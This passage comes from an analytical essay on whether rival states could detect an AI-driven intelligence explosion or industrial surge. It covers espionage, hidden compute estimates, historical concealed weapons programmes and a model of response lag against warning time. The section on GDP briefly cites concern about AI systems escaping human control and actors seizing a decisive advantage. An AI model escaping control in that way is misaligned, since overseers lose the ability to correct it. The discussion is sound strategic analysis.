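Third, AI development is decentralised. At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, some across several sites, and others are in Europe. Arnold thinks gathering intelligence is easier for China, because security at Western laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that faces few restrictions on domestic counterintelligence. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models.

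Finally, spying can itself cause escalation. An agent who learns how far a laboratory has got may also learn how to catch up with it, so the laboratory's government can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Daley finds the same problem in monitoring that both sides have agreed to. Records of chip use could show when a laboratory runs its experiments and how fast a country could mobilise its computers. The monitored state releases less data because it fears such leaks, and the monitoring state then asks for more access.

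Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM, but it does not help a rival work out what the leader is doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the worry about speed by saying that most projections give fully automated AI research months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, had suggested days to weeks. But the projections vary widely, and nobody has yet observed the process they describe. Their answer on decentralisation is stronger, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also rely on laboratories remaining as easy to spy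 on as they are now, which could change if the companies or their governments took security seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a way to learn about intent. Other states could demand transparency and gradually raise the pressure. If the leader refused and fortified its data centres instead, they would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But fortification is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a leader that merely feared sabotage would also have good reason to fortify its data centres.

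### Factories are easier to judge than algorithms

The critique is much weaker when rivals are worried about industrial growth. A steelworks is itself part of the capacity they fear, whereas a data centre is only a proxy for the AI that runs in it. No discovery like DeepSeek's would let a country produce ten times as much steel with almost no extra ore or energy.

Speed is also less of a problem. Even the very fast industrial growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe would take about a year per doubling at first, whereas MAIM's critics worry about changes over days or weeks. Decentralisation hardly matters for national totals, because a thousand scattered factories need about as much ore and electricity as the same factories in one province. Since satellites and foreign customs records supply much of the evidence, a rival can follow industrial growth without putting spies in laboratories.

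False positives are a serious problem because the same factories can serve civilian or military purposes. A car plant can make military vehicles, and a drone factory can supply farmers or an army. A rival may measure industrial growth accurately and still not know how much of it is for war. The leader may not have decided either, since a government might build factories for prosperity and find a military use for them later. Better images would therefore make a rival surer of the leader's potential strength but would not help it much in judging how dangerous the leader is.

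The other weakness is the order of events. If an intelligence explosion comes before an industrial one, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, Arnold's objections apply fully to the early stage but much less to the later one. By then, the leader may already have used its AI to gain an advantage that doesn't depend on factories.

### GDP as a warning measure

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo 2020) is an earlier argument against watching GDP, based on the same concern about the order of events. For Kokotajlo, the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He was mainly worried about AI systems that escape human control, but some of his scenarios involve people using AI against other people. A rival would reach its own point of no return when it could no longer stop the leader from gaining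 a decisive advantage.

Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them at the same time, and several reasons why growth might come second. Before a whole economy can speed up, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day would be too expensive for most jobs but might be worth the price to a political faction or an army. Countries in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it added little to GDP.

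One of Kokotajlo's scenarios would be hard to detect from physical evidence. A government requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to defeat its opponents. Foreign satellites would detect the same buildings, using about as much electricity as before.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo conceded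 that the example supported him less than he had thought. A rival would watch the GDP of the most advanced countries anyway, and he agreed that it would be a better measure than world GDP.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with the main conclusion. He expected a slower change, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one year. Four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be hard to miss. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thought companies could develop AI products so quickly that each generation would raise output before a much better one replaced it. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett instead noted that economists have found steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required such costly reorganisation that they could reduce output at first. Regulation could delay growth further. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad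 operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, so that very capable systems exist without making everybody rich.

These replies don't settle which event comes first, and Kokotajlo says his arguments are not conclusive. But they limit what a rival can infer from GDP. If the leader can win only by outproducing everyone, growth has to come before victory and will eventually appear in GDP, though it will be clearer in data on electricity and steel. If AI can bring a decisive advantage through weapons, cyberattacks or politics, normal GDP growth is no evidence of safety. Kokotajlo thought the share prices of AI companies were a better measure, since investors try to anticipate future profits. Share prices would be less useful for watching a state project with no shareholders.

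### How much AI capacity could a country hide today?

A leader might also have sites that outsiders can't see. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that ordinary data centres become detectable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they think a state actively trying to hide one could perhaps keep a larger one secret. They can't rule out hidden facilities of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one that large would be difficult. They stress that there is little research on active concealment.

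A facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 9 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and less than 1 per cent of the world total in January 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten also derive a looser limit on the size of a hidden cluster from the number of chips with no known owner, which may be about a million. Many of those chips probably belong to ordinary small companies. But the limit isn't strict, because knowing which company owns a chip doesn't reveal where the chip is or whether a government has taken it over.

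The AI Futures Project reached a similar answer with a different method. It estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before an agreement and that the United States enforces the agreement competently. The range would equal 15,000 to 210,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. This comparison is rough because the estimate concerns a future agreement. The project's staff also had different intuitions about covert programmes.

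Such a cluster could do useful research, but at a large disadvantage. The AI Futures Project guesses that cutting research computing by a factor of ten would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold, with a range of 3.5 to 8. A hidden project might make up some of the difference by stealing models or algorithms from larger projects. It would be tiny compared with an openly organised national effort. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 23 GW at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

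An AI growth surge may become easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training across many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing beyond the current frontier. But the same improvements would also make large, visible data centres more powerful, and a leader that wanted to run a whole economy with AI would still need enormous numbers of chips.

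Rivals also have sources of information that don't depend on a building's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip among the methods that could still work if developers split their work across small clusters. People are a particular risk for a leader that tries to hide the use of a known data centre. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company that automates its AI research without telling anyone, which would require no secret building. The objections it lists include that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and that leaks become more likely as more employees learn of the work and realise how important it is.

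## How states have hidden buildups inside civilian economies

Estimates of how much AI hardware a country could hide today involve a lot of guesswork because, as far as anyone knows, no government has tried to hide it on a large scale. Older weapons programmes offer better evidence, because several of the governments that hid them later lost a war or collapsed, and outsiders could then compare their estimates with the real figures. Some governments hid programmes with tens of thousands of staff for most of a decade or longer. No government is known to have hidden a rapid rise in its whole country's output, but outsiders have often misjudged how fast an arms industry was growing or what a factory was for.

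### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. German officers began to evade it almost at once. They started cooperating secretly with Soviet Russia in 1921, according to the encyclopedia article *German rearmament*, and the cooperation grew to include making banned weapons and training with them. The officers hid their programmes even from Germany's civilian government until 1926. The government then joined in but had too little money to rearm on a significant scale.

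German civil aviation provided cover for a future air force. The airline Lufthansa and many flying and gliding clubs kept pilots in practice, and manufacturers designed fast airliners that they could later turn into bombers. But the aircraft industry had only about 3,200 workers in 1932, so the hidden buildup was still small.

Germany's aircraft industry grew fast after Hitler came to power in January 1933. *Bombers and Bread* (Chambon, 2026) uses secret files from the German statistics office, which counted 8,357 aircraft workers in June 1933, 14,811 that December and 126,656 at the end of 1937. The workforce doubled about every 16 months from December 1933 to the end of 1937, but it was still only about 2 per cent of German industrial workers by then. The country was also recovering from the Depression, and by Chambon's rough estimate military spending explains only about a third of the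 fall in unemployment between 1932 and 1936. A foreigner who saw factories reopening could reasonably have attributed most of the reopenings to the recovery.

Rearmament as a whole was much larger. Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, puts it at 1 per cent of GDP in 1933 and 20 per cent in 1938. A table in *Populo Spring 2019* gives 3 per cent of national output in 1933, 8 per cent in 1935 and 17 per cent in 1938.

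The government kept much of this spending out of its accounts with Mefo bills. It set up a shell company, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Company), which paid arms manufacturers with these bills, which were promises to pay later. The state guaranteed them, so a manufacturer could exchange them for cash at the central bank or deposit them at a commercial one. The bills nominally ran for three months, but the government often extended them for up to five years. Banks recorded them as ordinary assets, and the military spending they financed did not appear in the budget. Chambon cites an estimate that the bills covered 60 to 70 per cent of the armed forces' spending in the mid-1930s, while Moorhouse says about half.

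The steel company Krupp also disguised its tank production as tractor production, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brueckeberg*. The secrecy ended in March 1935, when Hermann Göring revealed the air force on the 9th and Hitler announced conscription a week later.

Foreign experts already knew a lot by then. Desmond Morton ran Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small office that studied the German war economy. In a letter to Winston Churchill, Morton (1934) estimated that Germany had about 1,000 military aircraft, close to the French air minister's figure of 1,100. This was four months before the German government admitted to having an air force. Churchill, then a backbencher, also looked for indirect signs. In a speech held by the Churchill Archives Centre, he pointed out that the population of Dessau, home of the Junkers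 aircraft works, had grown by 13,000 in a year, though he acknowledged that not all the newcomers were workers. The British government's estimates of German air strength were generally more accurate than those of the press or backbenchers.

The British government badly misjudged the pace of Germany's air buildup. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister the following June, gave the House of Commons figures for Germany's current and future air strength. The newspaper report *British Decision* records that in May 1935 he told the House he still believed the figure for November 1934 but had been "completely wrong" about the future. Neither he nor his advisers had known how quickly Germany was speeding up production. This is the kind of mistake a rival would be most likely to make in an AI growth surge, because even an accurate count of factories gives little warning that the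 growth rate is about to rise.

By then the German government was exaggerating. Hitler had told the British foreign secretary that Germany had reached parity with Britain in the air (Hansard 1935), which was probably a boast. A government that hides its buildup while it is weak may have good reason to advertise or even overstate it once it thinks it can deter an attack.

The historian Wesley Wark, who studied the British intelligence files, found that Morton's centre gave clear and ominous warnings from the start. Wider British assessments were less steady. Secrecy limited what analysts could collect until 1935. Their assessments were deeply pessimistic by late 1936, then too confident in the last months before the war. These swings seem to have reflected the government's policies and preconceptions more than careful analysis of Germany.

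### Uranium plants in Tennessee and Iraq

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and used about 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP in its most expensive year. It hardly needed a civilian cover, because the country was at war and secret factories were going up in many places. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the main uranium plants stood, managers told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs.

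Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the records and found that Oak Ridge's electricity use peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month, an average of 269 MW. This was about 0.9 per cent of the roughly 22,700 million kilowatt-hours generated in the United States that month. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, had put the share at one-seventh in his 1987 autobiography, and a Department of Energy booklet repeats his figure. An enemy analyst with the national statistics might have noticed a share that large.

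Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company. Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 MW, about one-eighth of the authority's capacity. A spy could have learned a good deal from regional electricity figures but almost nothing from national ones.

Germany and Japan apparently never discovered the Manhattan Project during the roughly three years it was kept secret from them. The Soviet Union knew about it well before Hiroshima from documents that several scientists had passed along. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had also guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

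Four decades later Iraq copied one of the methods used at Oak Ridge. Machines called calutrons send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms needed for a bomb more sharply than that of the heavier ones. Iraq began working on calutrons in 1982, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams after the 1991 Gulf War, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole nuclear programme cost $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Iraq's economy was then worth very roughly $50 billion a year, so the programme took about 1 to 2 per cent of it.

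The largest calutron plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. It had its own 175 MW substation, equal to about 2 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity. The engineers buried the power line to the site and the cables between the buildings. They put up no anti-aircraft defences or rows of fences, although the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. A Yugoslav firm built the plant to Iraqi specifications, and the Iraqis then used its plans to build a second one at Ash Sharqat.

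The procurement was also hard to recognise. Calutrons use materials and electronics that any research laboratory could buy without a licence. The largest parts were iron magnet poles up to 4.5 metres across, which Iraq ordered from abroad as rough castings and finished at home. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, six European companies supplied more than 5,600 tonnes of iron. Davis and Kay leave open whether purchases on that scale should have made intelligence agencies suspicious.

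Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research site where Iraq developed its first calutrons. But they checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared, not the other buildings.

Foreign governments could see Tarmiya. During the war, analysts thought it might make missiles or hold centrifuges, which are another way of enriching uranium. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says they didn't think of calutrons because they assumed they would detect such a large and power-hungry project early, and because they thought nobody would choose a method the United States had abandoned as obsolete. But Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, and modern control systems made the old machines more productive. The physicist Gsponer (2001) disputes that nobody knew, and says he had worked out Iraq's interest in calutrons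 in 1979, years before the plant existed.

The discovery owed a lot to luck. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. The Americans concluded that the site was important and destroyed it in a large raid, though they still didn't know what it was for.

The first UN inspectors in Iraq ruled out centrifuges and missiles. A defector then described a huge project to enrich uranium with calutrons, and analysts noticed trucks moving large iron discs around. On 28 June 1991, guards refused to let inspectors into a military compound but allowed some of them to climb a water tower inside the fence. From there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the desert. Other inspectors drove around and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq admitted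 to its enrichment programmes soon afterwards, about nine years after starting work on calutrons.

Iraq was still some way from having a nuclear weapon when the bombing began, with eight of the 70 planned large separators running at Tarmiya. With all 70 working as designed, the plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, British intelligence later learned that Iraq might have had its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than the agencies had thought before the war.

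A rival that has missed one hidden programme may later suspect one that doesn't exist. The Iraq Inquiry records that British analysts admitted they had little intelligence on Iraq's programme and could not rule out more bomb material than they had believed. After this surprise, they tended to assume the worst about Iraq. In 2003 Britain joined an invasion to remove Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles.

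### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme was larger than Iraq's calutron programme and stayed hidden for longer. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 while expanding its work on them. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), nearly 50 research institutes and production plants worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five openly military sites. Some of the civilian sites belonged to the Academy of Sciences or to the ministries of health and agriculture, and others were part of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company founded in 1973.

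Biopreparat's civilian cover was convincing because much of it was true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that the staff divided their work about evenly between weapons and medicines. A visitor could have toured a working vaccine plant without learning that people in the next building grew anthrax. Later estimates put the staff of the whole Soviet bioweapons programme at up to 60,000, fewer than one in 2,000 Soviet workers, so no economic statistic would have revealed it.

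Some of the programme's scientists didn't know what they had joined. In 1974 the defence ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 staff. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he thought he was setting up a centre for basic research and realised its real purpose only once it was running. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection.

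Outsiders had clues. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible for years. In late 1989 Pasechnik defected to Britain. The Spectator (1993), which published his first interview, reported that his arrival confirmed earlier suspicions. The full scale became clear only after a second senior scientist defected in 1992. Western governments had therefore underestimated the programme for at least 16 years. Parts of it are still obscure, because even Biopreparat's managers had no access to the most senior decisions.

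### Gaps that did not exist and a burden that did

During the Cold War, American analysts also badly misjudged weapons that the Soviet Union displayed openly. In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air show. By the usual account, ten flew past, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign guests counted 28. Some American analysts then forecast that the Soviet Union would have 600 to 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. It built fewer than 100 Bisons. Fear of a "bomber gap" faded after American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956.

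Fears of a "missile gap" followed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, analysts had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably about four.

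In both cases, analysts started with what Soviet factories might be able to build and assumed they would build it. A leader in an AI growth surge could encourage the same error by exaggerating its progress.

The CIA, by contrast, underestimated Soviet military spending. Its analysts counted tanks, ships and aircraft, then multiplied each number by an estimated price in roubles. They concluded that defence took about 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet national output. In 1976 they learned that Soviet weapons cost far more than they had assumed, and the CIA roughly doubled its estimate. A later CIA paper, *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, puts the defence share at 11 to 13 per cent throughout 1967 to 1977.

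The revision mostly raised the estimated cost of the Soviet arsenal rather than its estimated size. It implied that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than Americans had believed, so the bigger burden was in one sense a sign of weakness. Some critics doubted that prices explained the whole increase, because the implied cost of weapons and military construction had roughly quadrupled.

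Analysts also had trouble recognising a change in the growth rate. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had believed that Soviet military spending began to slow in 1976, but their 1986 report concluded that the slowdown had begun in 1974, twelve years before the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

### China's missile silos

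In a more recent test, outsiders found China's new missile silos within months. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) identified 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in the Gansu desert. A year earlier, the Pentagon had estimated that China had about 100 intercontinental missiles in total. The builders had covered each silo with a large shelter, but Lewis and Eveleth recognised the shelters because similar ones stood at a missile training area, where silo parts had been visible outside them.

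The silos stood about 3 km apart over some 1,800 square kilometres. A single high-resolution image covers less than a twentieth of that area, so Lewis and Eveleth relied on the satellite company Planet, which photographs such places almost daily with pixels of about 3 metres. They first dated the start of construction to after February 2021. When they rechecked older images, they found that they had overlooked work that began in March 2020.

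Once analysts knew the pattern, they found the next sites faster. The first field became public about 15 months after work began, but most of the building there happened in the last few months. Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports that work on the second field, near Hami, began in March 2021 and that the field became public about four months later, on 26 July. Lee's *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* identified the third in free Sentinel-2 images. Work there had begun by mid-May, and the find became public on 12 August. American intelligence agencies may have known about some of these sites earlier.

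Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm. If China wanted outsiders to find the silos, it may have meant them as a costly bargaining chip, as the news article *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* suggested. Lewis thought China might be building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit. The United States once considered building 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles for the same reason.

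The images could not show how many silos would hold missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon judged in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, out of as many as 320 in the three fields. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads, but they can reach that total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Five years after the discovery, about a quarter of the estimated stockpile may therefore depend on an assumption about what the silos contain.

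Older forecasts of China's arsenal also give reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s.

### What stays hidden

| Programme | Size relative to the economy | Time before outsiders understood it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
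| German rearmament from 1933 | 3 to 8 per cent of output by 1935 | Under two years for its existence, longer for its pace | Industrial intelligence, then Germany's own announcement |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4 per cent of output at its peak | About three years for Germany and Japan | The bombing of Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat and related institutes | Fewer than one worker in 2,000 | At least 16 years | Defectors |
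| Iraqi calutrons | 1 to 2 per cent of output for the whole nuclear programme | About nine years | A stray air attack, a defector and inspectors |
| Chinese silo fields | Small, but no public figure | 3 to 15 months | Commercial and free satellite images |

Smaller programmes generally stayed hidden for longer. The Chinese silos are an exception, because they were small relative to China's economy but analysts had already seen their layout elsewhere. Tarmiya covered much less ground than the silos, but it was still a large industrial site, and analysts had examined it and misunderstood its purpose. Ambiguity seems to have protected these programmes at least as well as small size did, since there is an innocent explanation for a vaccine plant or an iron casting but hardly any for a grid of missile silos.

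Reviews in History's *The Image of the Enemy* repeats the historian Ernest May's point that intelligence agencies are usually better at judging an enemy's resources than its intentions. Iraq only partly fits this rule. Analysts misjudged a physical resource because they had the wrong idea of what a sensible government would build.

None of these programmes matches an AI growth surge in scale. German rearmament comes nearest, and the German government hid the budget for it far better than the aircraft. The CIA's mistake was also about spending, since its analysts had a much better idea of how many tanks the Soviet Union had than of what they cost. Both cases are further reasons to trust physical counts over figures for GDP or military budgets.

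But a surge could also make a secret weapons programme easier to hide. Suppose a government can conceal a programme worth 1 per cent of its output, roughly the scale of the Iraqi one. If its economy grows tenfold, that share would equal a tenth of its original output. Rivals might track the overall growth quite accurately and still miss an arms programme as large, relative to the original economy, as German rearmament was in the mid-1930s.

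The historical record omits programmes that were never exposed, so the longest concealment in the table is probably not the longest that has happened. Iraq's calutrons came to light because Iraq lost a war, and Biopreparat because two scientists left. Without those events, both might still be rumours or entirely unknown. But the record may also overstate how long some programmes stayed hidden, because intelligence agencies often keep their detections secret.

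This selection problem is much less serious for total output, because a country that had secretly doubled its industry would have left behind mines, power stations and larger towns, whereas a secret laboratory can close without leaving a trace. Economic historians have reconstructed the national accounts of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in detail. They have found hidden budgets, false prices and, in the Soviet case, inflated official growth figures, but no hidden industrial boom.

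## How much growth is missed before a rival acts

A government facing an AI growth surge would have to act on outdated information, whereas historians had decades to work out what Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had really produced. Each step between seeing a new factory and responding to it would make the information older. A nine-month delay hardly matters when an economy takes 25 years to double, but an economy that doubled every month would grow 512-fold in that time.

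### Where the time goes

The response lag has five stages: observation, publication, interpretation, political decision and effect. They can overlap, but adding up their durations gives a reasonable first estimate of the lag.

Outsiders can usually observe a site's growth quickly. Satellites take low-resolution images of most sites about every three days, according to Epoch AI, although clouds sometimes block the view and high-resolution images are sporadic. Permits and company filings appear at irregular intervals, so a site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW when analysts first record that it has passed 1 GW. But outsiders can also see a building before its owner can use it. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts running about 150 days after builders finish the roof, so a rival that photographs the new roof would get about five months' notice.

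A rival that relies on official statistics must wait for them to be published. China usually releases its first customs figures within two weeks of the end of the month, and the United States takes about five weeks. The American government normally publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP a month after the quarter ends, when the activity it describes is on average two and a half months old. It then revises the estimate over the next two months and again in later years. These revisions typically change the annualised growth rate by about a percentage point, which could hide the start of a surge but not a yearly doubling of GDP.

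Interpretation can take much longer. China's missile silo fields became public between three and 15 months after work on them began, and American intelligence agencies took 12 years to settle when Soviet military spending had slowed. A surge in total output would be harder to misread, but analysts would still want several months of data before ruling out an ordinary boom.

Governments can decide quickly when they feel threatened. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after the first American photographs of Soviet missile sites there. Spending decisions are slower. Congress authorised subsidies for American chip plants in January 2021 but did not provide the money until August 2022.

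How long a response takes to have an effect depends on the type of response. An export ban can start to work within weeks, but a rival that wants more computing power has to buy or build it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait at about half a year for tens of thousands of chips, one to two years for a data centre, and four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip plant. Some data centres are built faster, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days. Getting electricity may take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of an American data centre but an average of four years to get power.

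The best data on construction times are for chip plants. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) looked at about 635 new plants from 1990 to 2020 and found an average of 682 days between the start of construction and the start of production, not counting time spent on permits. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. The average for American plants rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

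| Stage | Quick case | Slow case | Nine-month example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 days | Several weeks | 2 weeks |
| Publication | None, if the rival has its own satellites | 1 to 3 months | 2 months |
| Interpretation | A few months | Years | 3 months |
| Political decision | About a week | More than a year | 2 months |
| Effect | Weeks, for an export ban | 4 to 5 years, for a new chip plant | 6 weeks |

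Nobody has measured the whole lag between a surge and a rival's response, and the split in the last column is a guess. Nine months seems plausible for a response that needs no new construction, while three years seems more realistic for one that does.

### The growth missed

If an economy starts at size Y0 and doubles every T years, its size after t years is Y0 × 2^(t/T). Suppose a rival's response to something it sees takes effect L years later. By then the economy has grown by a factor of:

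growth missed = 2^(L/T)

With a lag of nine months, this factor is 1.02 if the doubling time is 25 years, about 1.7 if it is one year, 8 if it is three months, and 512 if it is one month. The factor depends only on how many doublings fit into the lag, so a three-year lag with yearly doubling also gives 8.

Forethought uses the monthly case to ask whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If the company started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everybody else has. Forethought thinks it unlikely that physical capital would double this fast immediately after AGI, but later judged it more plausible after AI has improved well beyond AGI.

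A competent analyst would allow for the delay. If the figures are nine months old and output doubles every year, multiplying them by 1.7 gives a fair estimate of current output. But the analyst has to know the doubling time. One who thought it was two years would multiply by only 1.3 and get an estimate 23 per cent too low. The British government made this kind of mistake about German aircraft production in 1934.

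### From lag to warning time

Missing a lot of growth does little harm if the leader is still far from a decisive advantage. Suppose that rivals notice the surge when the leader's economy has reached size N, and that its lead becomes decisive at size D. The economy has to double log2(D/N) times in between, and each doubling takes T years. Subtracting the response lag gives:

warning time = T × log2(D/N) − L

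The table uses a hundredfold ratio between the two sizes, which takes about 6.6 doublings, and a lag of nine months.

| Doubling time | Growth missed | Time to grow a hundredfold | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1.02 times | 166 years | 165 years |
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 33 years | 32 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 times | 6.6 years | 5.9 years |
| 3 months | 8 times | 20 months | 11 months |
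| 41 days | 100 times | 9 months | None |
| 1 month | 512 times | 6.6 months | Minus 2.4 months |

A negative number means that the lead becomes decisive before the response takes effect. The break-even doubling time is L / log2(D/N), or about 41 days for a nine-month response. For a three-year response, it is about five and a half months, and with yearly doubling the response takes effect 3.6 years before the lead becomes decisive.

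The formula assumes that the rival's economy doesn't grow. If it does, T should be the time that the ratio of the surging economy to the rival's takes to double. A rival with an ordinary growth rate, whose economy doubles every 30 years, would lengthen a one-year doubling time only to 1.03 years. A rival that had its own surge and doubled its economy every two years would lengthen the doubling time to two years.

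Nobody knows how large a decisive lead would have to be. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses a hundredfold income gap as a benchmark for extreme divergence and says the exact number isn't important, but it matters more for warning time. The better-armed side in a war might need much less than a hundred times its opponent's output. If a tenfold lead were enough, yearly doubling would leave 2.6 years of warning instead of 5.9, and the break-even doubling time would be 82 days.

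Each time the ratio between the two sizes halves, the rival loses exactly one doubling time. With yearly doubling, a rival that notices the surge one doubling late loses a year, more than it could regain by eliminating a nine-month lag. With monthly doubling, it loses only a month, and most of the delay comes from the lag. So a government that expects yearly doubling should worry more about recognising the surge early than about speeding up its procedures.

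### When growth keeps speeding up

Growth in an AI surge might not keep a constant doubling time. If an economy can turn its output into more robots and AI workers, and these then produce more output, its growth rate rises as it gets larger. Forethought illustrates this superexponential growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where the constant k sets the speed, so when the economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too. Doubling from any size Y takes 1/(2kY) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months, and the equation gives infinite output at two years. Real growth would have to slow down before then, but the equation can still describe growth until that slowdown.

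If each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the first takes T years, the economy reaches R times its initial size after 2T × (1 − 1/R) years. With a first doubling of one year, it grows a hundredfold in 1.98 years, compared with 6.6 years at a steady rate. A nine-month lag then leaves 1.2 years of warning. The same lag leaves no warning if the first doubling takes about four and a half months. At a steady rate, the economy would have to double every 41 days for that to happen, so a rival could run out of time even though the growth it first noticed was much slower than a 41-day doubling.

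The early figures would not look especially alarming. In the first nine months this economy grows by a factor of 1.6, slightly less than the 1.7 it would reach by doubling steadily every year, because most of the acceleration comes later. An analyst who fitted a constant growth rate to those months would think there were years left.

For robots, Davidson and Hadshar give a range of one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles, and the hyperbolic equation is at the fast end of that range. If the growth rate rises smoothly and doubles after three doublings, the first of which takes a year, hundredfold growth takes about 3.8 years and leaves 3.1 years of warning. If the growth rate doubles after five doublings instead, the warning time is 3.9 years.

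Noticing a surge late hurts a rival far more when growth accelerates. In the next table, the lag is again nine months, the first doubling takes a year, and the lead becomes decisive when the economy reaches a hundred times its original size.

| Size when rivals notice | Warning time, steady yearly doubling | Warning time, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
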